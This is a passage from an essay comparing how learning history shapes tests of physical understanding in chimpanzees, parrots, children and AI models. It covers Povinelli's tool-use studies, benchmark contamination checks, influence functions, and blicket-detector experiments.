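Rearing affects how well chimpanzees use tools. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) display limited behavioural flexibility* describes a study in which captive-reared chimpanzees were less likely than wild-born ones to get juice out of a bottle with a stick. In another study, wild-born chimpanzees living in captivity did better with a reaching tool than captive-reared ones, including those raised by their own mothers. Losing a mother therefore can't be the whole explanation. But contact with people can help. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* cites a comparison in which chimpanzees raised in a human cultural environment were the best at choosing a rake that worked. Povinelli's seven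 chimpanzees grew up in captivity with a great deal of human contact, so it is hard to tell from these findings whether their history helped or harmed them.

Povinelli replies that his chimpanzees had plenty of relevant experience. He estimates that each one took part in more than 15,000 test sessions of 10 to 15 trials, or at least 150,000 trials. His staff also kept notebooks of what the animals did outside testing, and from ten years of entries he lists 32 kinds of spontaneous tool use. For example, Apollo pried at the metal cover of a food bin with a screwdriver, and Kara chewed paper towels into a wad to soak up juice. He adds that wild chimpanzees suffer too. In one study of more than 130 deaths, illness caused 58 per cent.

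Povinelli says the notebooks were haphazard, and they can't show that the chimpanzees had every experience that matters. But a generally stunting upbringing should have made them slow to learn the tools, and he reports that they could learn almost any tool task he gave them. They had trouble when he changed the problem. Critics therefore need a narrower explanation, such as the one Boesch draws from life in the trees, where a chimpanzee 40 metres up has to know whether a dead branch is still connected to the trunk. Povinelli answers that the animal could learn which objects move together without any idea of physical connection. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether chimpanzees that grew up in trees would have passed his tests, and he suggests testing wild chimpanzees only as a thought experiment.

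Buckner and Povinelli cite the same experiment for opposite purposes. Buckner lists Kaminski and colleagues (2004) as a case where other chimpanzees passed tests that Povinelli's had failed, while Povinelli lists it as confirmation of his key findings.

Povinelli also uses experience to discount successes, as he did with Tomasello's transparent barriers. By the same reasoning, an ape that has done 150,000 trials may pass a new tool-use test by using what it already knows about pulling and contact. However, we should also take its failures more seriously after so much practice, because inexperience is a less plausible explanation for them.

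### What earlier trials may have taught

An animal's history includes the experiment itself. Hanus and Call hid food in one of two cups on a balance beam, and their chimpanzees chose the lower cup from the first trial. When the experimenter pushed one side down instead, the chimpanzees had no preference. Povinelli suspected that they were following a simple rule of looking for food below where someone let go of it. His team put a grape in one cup and a heavier lead weight in the other. Over 16 trials, his chimpanzees continued to prefer the lower cup, although it contained only lead.

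Buckner objects that these chimpanzees had never had a trial with something in both cups, and could not see that both were full. Earlier trials may have taught them that only one cup ever contains anything. If so, even an animal that understood weight would choose the lower cup, and finding lead there would not contradict what it had learned. An easy test is to let chimpanzees watch the experimenter fill both cups. If they understand weight and know that lead is heavier than a grape, they should switch to the upper cup.

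Training can also teach an animal a shortcut that keeps it from showing what else it can do. Povinelli's chimpanzees learned to sort objects by weight when colour also marked which ones were heavy. In a later experiment, they learned objects' weights through free play but then did not sort them correctly. Povinelli concluded that they had only learned to link colours with places. Buckner replies that they had no reason to adopt a strategy based on weight, because colour had been enough for the earlier task. The result is good evidence of what the chimpanzees learned from that training, but weaker evidence of what they could have learned from different training.

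### Networks with a complete record

Researchers who train a small network from scratch choose every example it learns from. They can also train a second copy on different examples, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. The taxi networks all had the same map to learn, so the random-walk network probably recovered better from detours because its training data was different.

A complete record shows what a network's training left out, but what counts as new still has to be defined. Othello-GPT made legal moves after an opening left out of its training, but these new sequences contained the same kinds of captures along the same rows as other games. Some of its rules cover only one part of the board, so a harder test would remove from training every game in which discs change colour along one particular diagonal. A network with a general rule for captures might still predict legal captures on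 that diagonal, while one with a separate rule for each line would have no rule for it.

### When the answer may be in the training text

Nobody could read all of a large language model's training text, and developers often keep it private. Contamination occurs when that text includes a test's questions or answers, so that the model can recall them. A model can also adapt the answer to a similar question, which is called near-match retrieval. For example, many articles say that an animal should move food away from the hole in a trap tube. If a question describes a tube with plugged ends, so that food can only come out through the hole, a model that relies on the near match will give the wrong answer.

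The most direct check is to search the training text for long runs of words from the test. This requires access to the text, and it misses paraphrases and translations.

Another check uses the order of the questions. Suppose a test's authors published its questions in an arbitrary order. An investigator calculates the probability that the model gives to the whole list in that order and in $k$ random orders. If the model has never read the list, the published order is no more likely than the others to come first, so

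$$P(\text{published order ranks first})=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With 99 random orders, that would happen by luck only 1 per cent of the time. But a model could pass this check after reading the questions separately.

A third method compares the published questions with new ones of equal difficulty. Let $a$ be the score on new questions and $c$ the share of published questions whose answers the model remembers. If it always gets those right and solves the rest at its usual rate, its score on the published test is

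$$s=c+(1-c)a\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

A model that scores 80 per cent on the published test and 60 per cent on new questions would have memorised half of the published answers.

The formula can mislead when the new questions differ in other ways. Applied literally to GPT-5.2's lower scores on ARC puzzles with unfamiliar symbols, it would imply that the model remembered about 40 per cent of the published answers. That estimate is probably far too high, because a model can do better on a familiar format without remembering any answers.

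None of these methods identifies the text behind a particular answer. In principle, one could retrain the model without a given passage and see whether the answer changed. For small networks this is practical, but for large ones researchers have to estimate the result. One technique, called influence functions, estimates how much the penalty on an answer $q$ would rise if training had left out an example $z$:

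$$\Delta L(q)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\nabla L$ is the rate at which the penalty changes with each parameter. $H$ describes how the slope of the average training penalty changes as the parameters change. A large value of the whole expression means that learning from $z$ made the answer $q$ more likely. Since $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, researchers must approximate it in large models.

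Suppose a model correctly answers a question about soup on a stove. If the training passages that most influenced the answer are all about soup on stoves, near-match retrieval is a good explanation. If they are also about radiators, kettles and sunlight, the model may have learned something more general about heat. Influence alone can't establish which explanation is right, because it doesn't show how the model used what it learned.

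### Can knowledge from text be a world model?

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, rather than individual agents. When people develop a theory of how something works, they test it against the world and revise it if it fails. Passing a theory on is a separate process that works equally well whether the theory is true or false. A model trained to continue text learns what people write about the world, and may repeat their mistakes along with their discoveries.

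The usual definition of a world model, however, concerns what a system represents and how it uses that representation, not how the system acquired it. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others. Someone who has never been to sea can read why ships float and then work out what will happen to a ship with a hole in it. Text can include accounts of what happened when people changed things, so a reader can learn the results of experiments without doing any.

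Learning from text shouldn't disqualify a system from having a world model. A critic could answer that the person reading about ships has at least played with floating things in the bath. That experience helps to connect the words with the world and to expose a bad explanation. But this objection shows only that knowledge from text may be incomplete or hard to correct, and an inaccurate world model is still a world model. The better test is whether the system can use its knowledge in cases that differ from those in the text. A library fails this test because it contains the principle of flotation but can't apply it to a new ship.

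The source does affect what a correct answer shows, especially on contrast (b), whether a system represents unobservable causes. English uses "force" for what shoves, falling branches and taut ropes have in common. Povinelli describes human language as full of folk physics, and thinks people use language to exchange explanations of why things happen. A language model that applies "force" correctly to all three cases may have taken the grouping from people, while an ape would have had to form it without words. The model might now have the concept, but its success wouldn't show that a learner can discover force by observing how things move. A network trained only on moving objects would test that better.

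### Watching, acting and reading

Experiments with a "blicket detector" help separate what a learner can get from each source. The detector is a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes two are required. Suppose blocks A and B together light it. Either block might be enough alone, only A might be, only B might be, or both might be required. Trying each block alone distinguishes these four possibilities.

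| Possible explanation | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is a blicket, and one is enough | Lights | Stays dark |
| Only B is a blicket, and one is enough | Stays dark | Lights |
| Both are blickets, and one is enough | Lights | Lights |
| Both are blickets, and the machine needs two | Stays dark | Stays dark |

A child who copies the demonstration will light the machine every time without finding out which explanation is true. Watching someone else try the blocks separately, or reading a report of it, would give the child the same information as trying them. But a learner who acts can choose the most useful test instead of depending on what someone else did.

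Yiu and colleagues report that four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by playing with the machine. The researchers then described the children's results to several language models, including versions of GPT and Google's PaLM, and the models struggled to work out the rule. The models had trouble drawing the right conclusion from experiments the children had chosen, and they had no chance to explore for themselves. Unlike the children, they may also have already encountered descriptions of the machine, because psychologists had been publishing blicket experiments for two decades.

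In their other experiment, people and models had to find a substitute for a missing tool. For example, someone holding a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The lid goes with coffee but doesn't help, while the pot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2 per cent of the time and adults 95.7 per cent. The models were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

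These results come from 2023 models, and the broad conclusion no longer holds up well. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a current system can find many unstated rules by acting. But a final score doesn't show whether the system chose informative actions or just tried many. Researchers could give an agent a disguised blicket machine and count how many tests it uses beyond the two it needs. They could also give a second copy of the agent the full record of the first copy's tests, then ask both about the rule. If the second copy did just as well, the first would have benefited from the information its tests produced, not from acting. If a copy did better when it chose its own tests than when it was given a record of random ones, that would show that it chose well.

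### Do animals look for explanations?

An animal might explore only to get food or because it likes new things. *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* (Völter, Lambert and Huber, 2020) proposes stricter signs that it wants an explanation. The animal looks for information, without a direct reward, after something conflicts with what it knows. It may also act in a way that could reveal the cause. Human infants do this before their first birthday. After seeing a toy car roll off an edge without falling, they tended to drop the car, and after seeing it apparently pass through a wall, they tended to bang it.

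In a 2001 study by Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii, chimpanzees spent six months learning to stand a block upright for food. The experimenters then secretly swapped it for an identical-looking block that could not stand. None of the chimpanzees examined it. Of 18 five-year-old children given the same problem, 61 per cent inspected the bottom of the block at least once, and two asked "Why?" Povinelli suggests that chimpanzees may be interested in what happens but not in why.

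Völter and colleagues point out that the two groups had learned the task very differently. The children had a demonstration, spoken instructions and two practice trials, so they knew that the block was supposed to stand. The chimpanzees may have learned only a series of movements that brought food, and so blamed their own movements when the food stopped. They had also encountered faulty blocks with slightly bevelled ends, which they explored about as much as the children did. When they later got the identical-looking block, its failure to stand may no longer have surprised them.

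Another problem with the experiment was that a block that couldn't stand also brought no food. Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*. They trained 17 kea, a curious species of New Zealand parrot, to release a peanut by pushing a stick into a box. In some later trials they secretly disconnected the mechanism and delivered the peanut by hand. The birds then had 30 seconds to look inside. Fifteen of the 17 did so at least once, but they were no more likely to look when the mechanism had failed ($p=0.94$). Three-year-old children were more likely to look after a failure, particularly when the experimenter was away.

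The kea were therefore curious, but not noticeably about the failure. The study can't rule out a modest effect. Smith and colleagues calculated beforehand that they had only a 66 to 74 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected. The birds may also have cared less about a broken mechanism because the peanut still arrived.

Exploration can be useful to an animal even when the animal isn't looking for an explanation. In an experiment that Völter and colleagues describe, kea and New Caledonian crows had to choose tools whose weight or rigidity they could discover only by handling them. Both species chose working tools more often than chance, but only if they had explored the objects earlier. The birds learned causally useful facts this way, but they apparently weren't trying to answer a question about the task, since they didn't handle the objects differently once they knew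 what it required.

Another parrot species, the kakariki, came closer to doing so. The birds increased their exploration most when experimenters put a ball bearing inside a familiar ball, which changed how the ball moved but not how it looked. They also spent longer exploring objects whose balance point didn't match their shape. This fits the idea that the birds were interested in objects that violated their expectations, but they may simply have enjoyed objects that wobble.

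Researchers could adapt the kea experiment for AI agents by reporting success whether or not a tool had worked, then checking whether the agent investigated the fault. The results would need careful interpretation. An agent told to finish quickly has a reason to move on. One trained on human text might investigate because its training data contains many accounts of people checking why something broke, and that is what usually comes next in them.

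### Differences that need new controls, and differences that matter more

Some differences in learning history only change which controls researchers need. Because a language model is trained on a huge amount of text, researchers need to test it with new questions and changed premises, much as they need to give unfamiliar problems to an ape that has used tools for years. When an ape's early life is unrecorded or a model's training text is secret, researchers can compare the subject with others whose histories they know. For models, they can train the comparison systems themselves.

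Other differences limit what we can infer about one case from the other. An animal starts life with evolved dispositions, while a network trained from scratch starts with random parameters. If such a network learned to represent force from data about moving objects, that would prove that the data were sufficient, but not that apes learn about force from similar data. Animals also explore from their own motives, whereas an AI agent's exploration depends heavily on its training and instructions, so a failure to investigate may mean different things in each.

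The most important difference is in the rival explanations. When an ape chooses a light box, Povinelli's alternative to a concept of weight is a memory of how hard such boxes are to lift. A model trained only on text has never lifted anything, so the corresponding alternative is a memory of what people have written about boxes. Unfamiliar wording or an invented world could help rule out memory of text. To rule out an ape's memory of lifting, the experimenter would instead need something like the heavy box with a counterweight.
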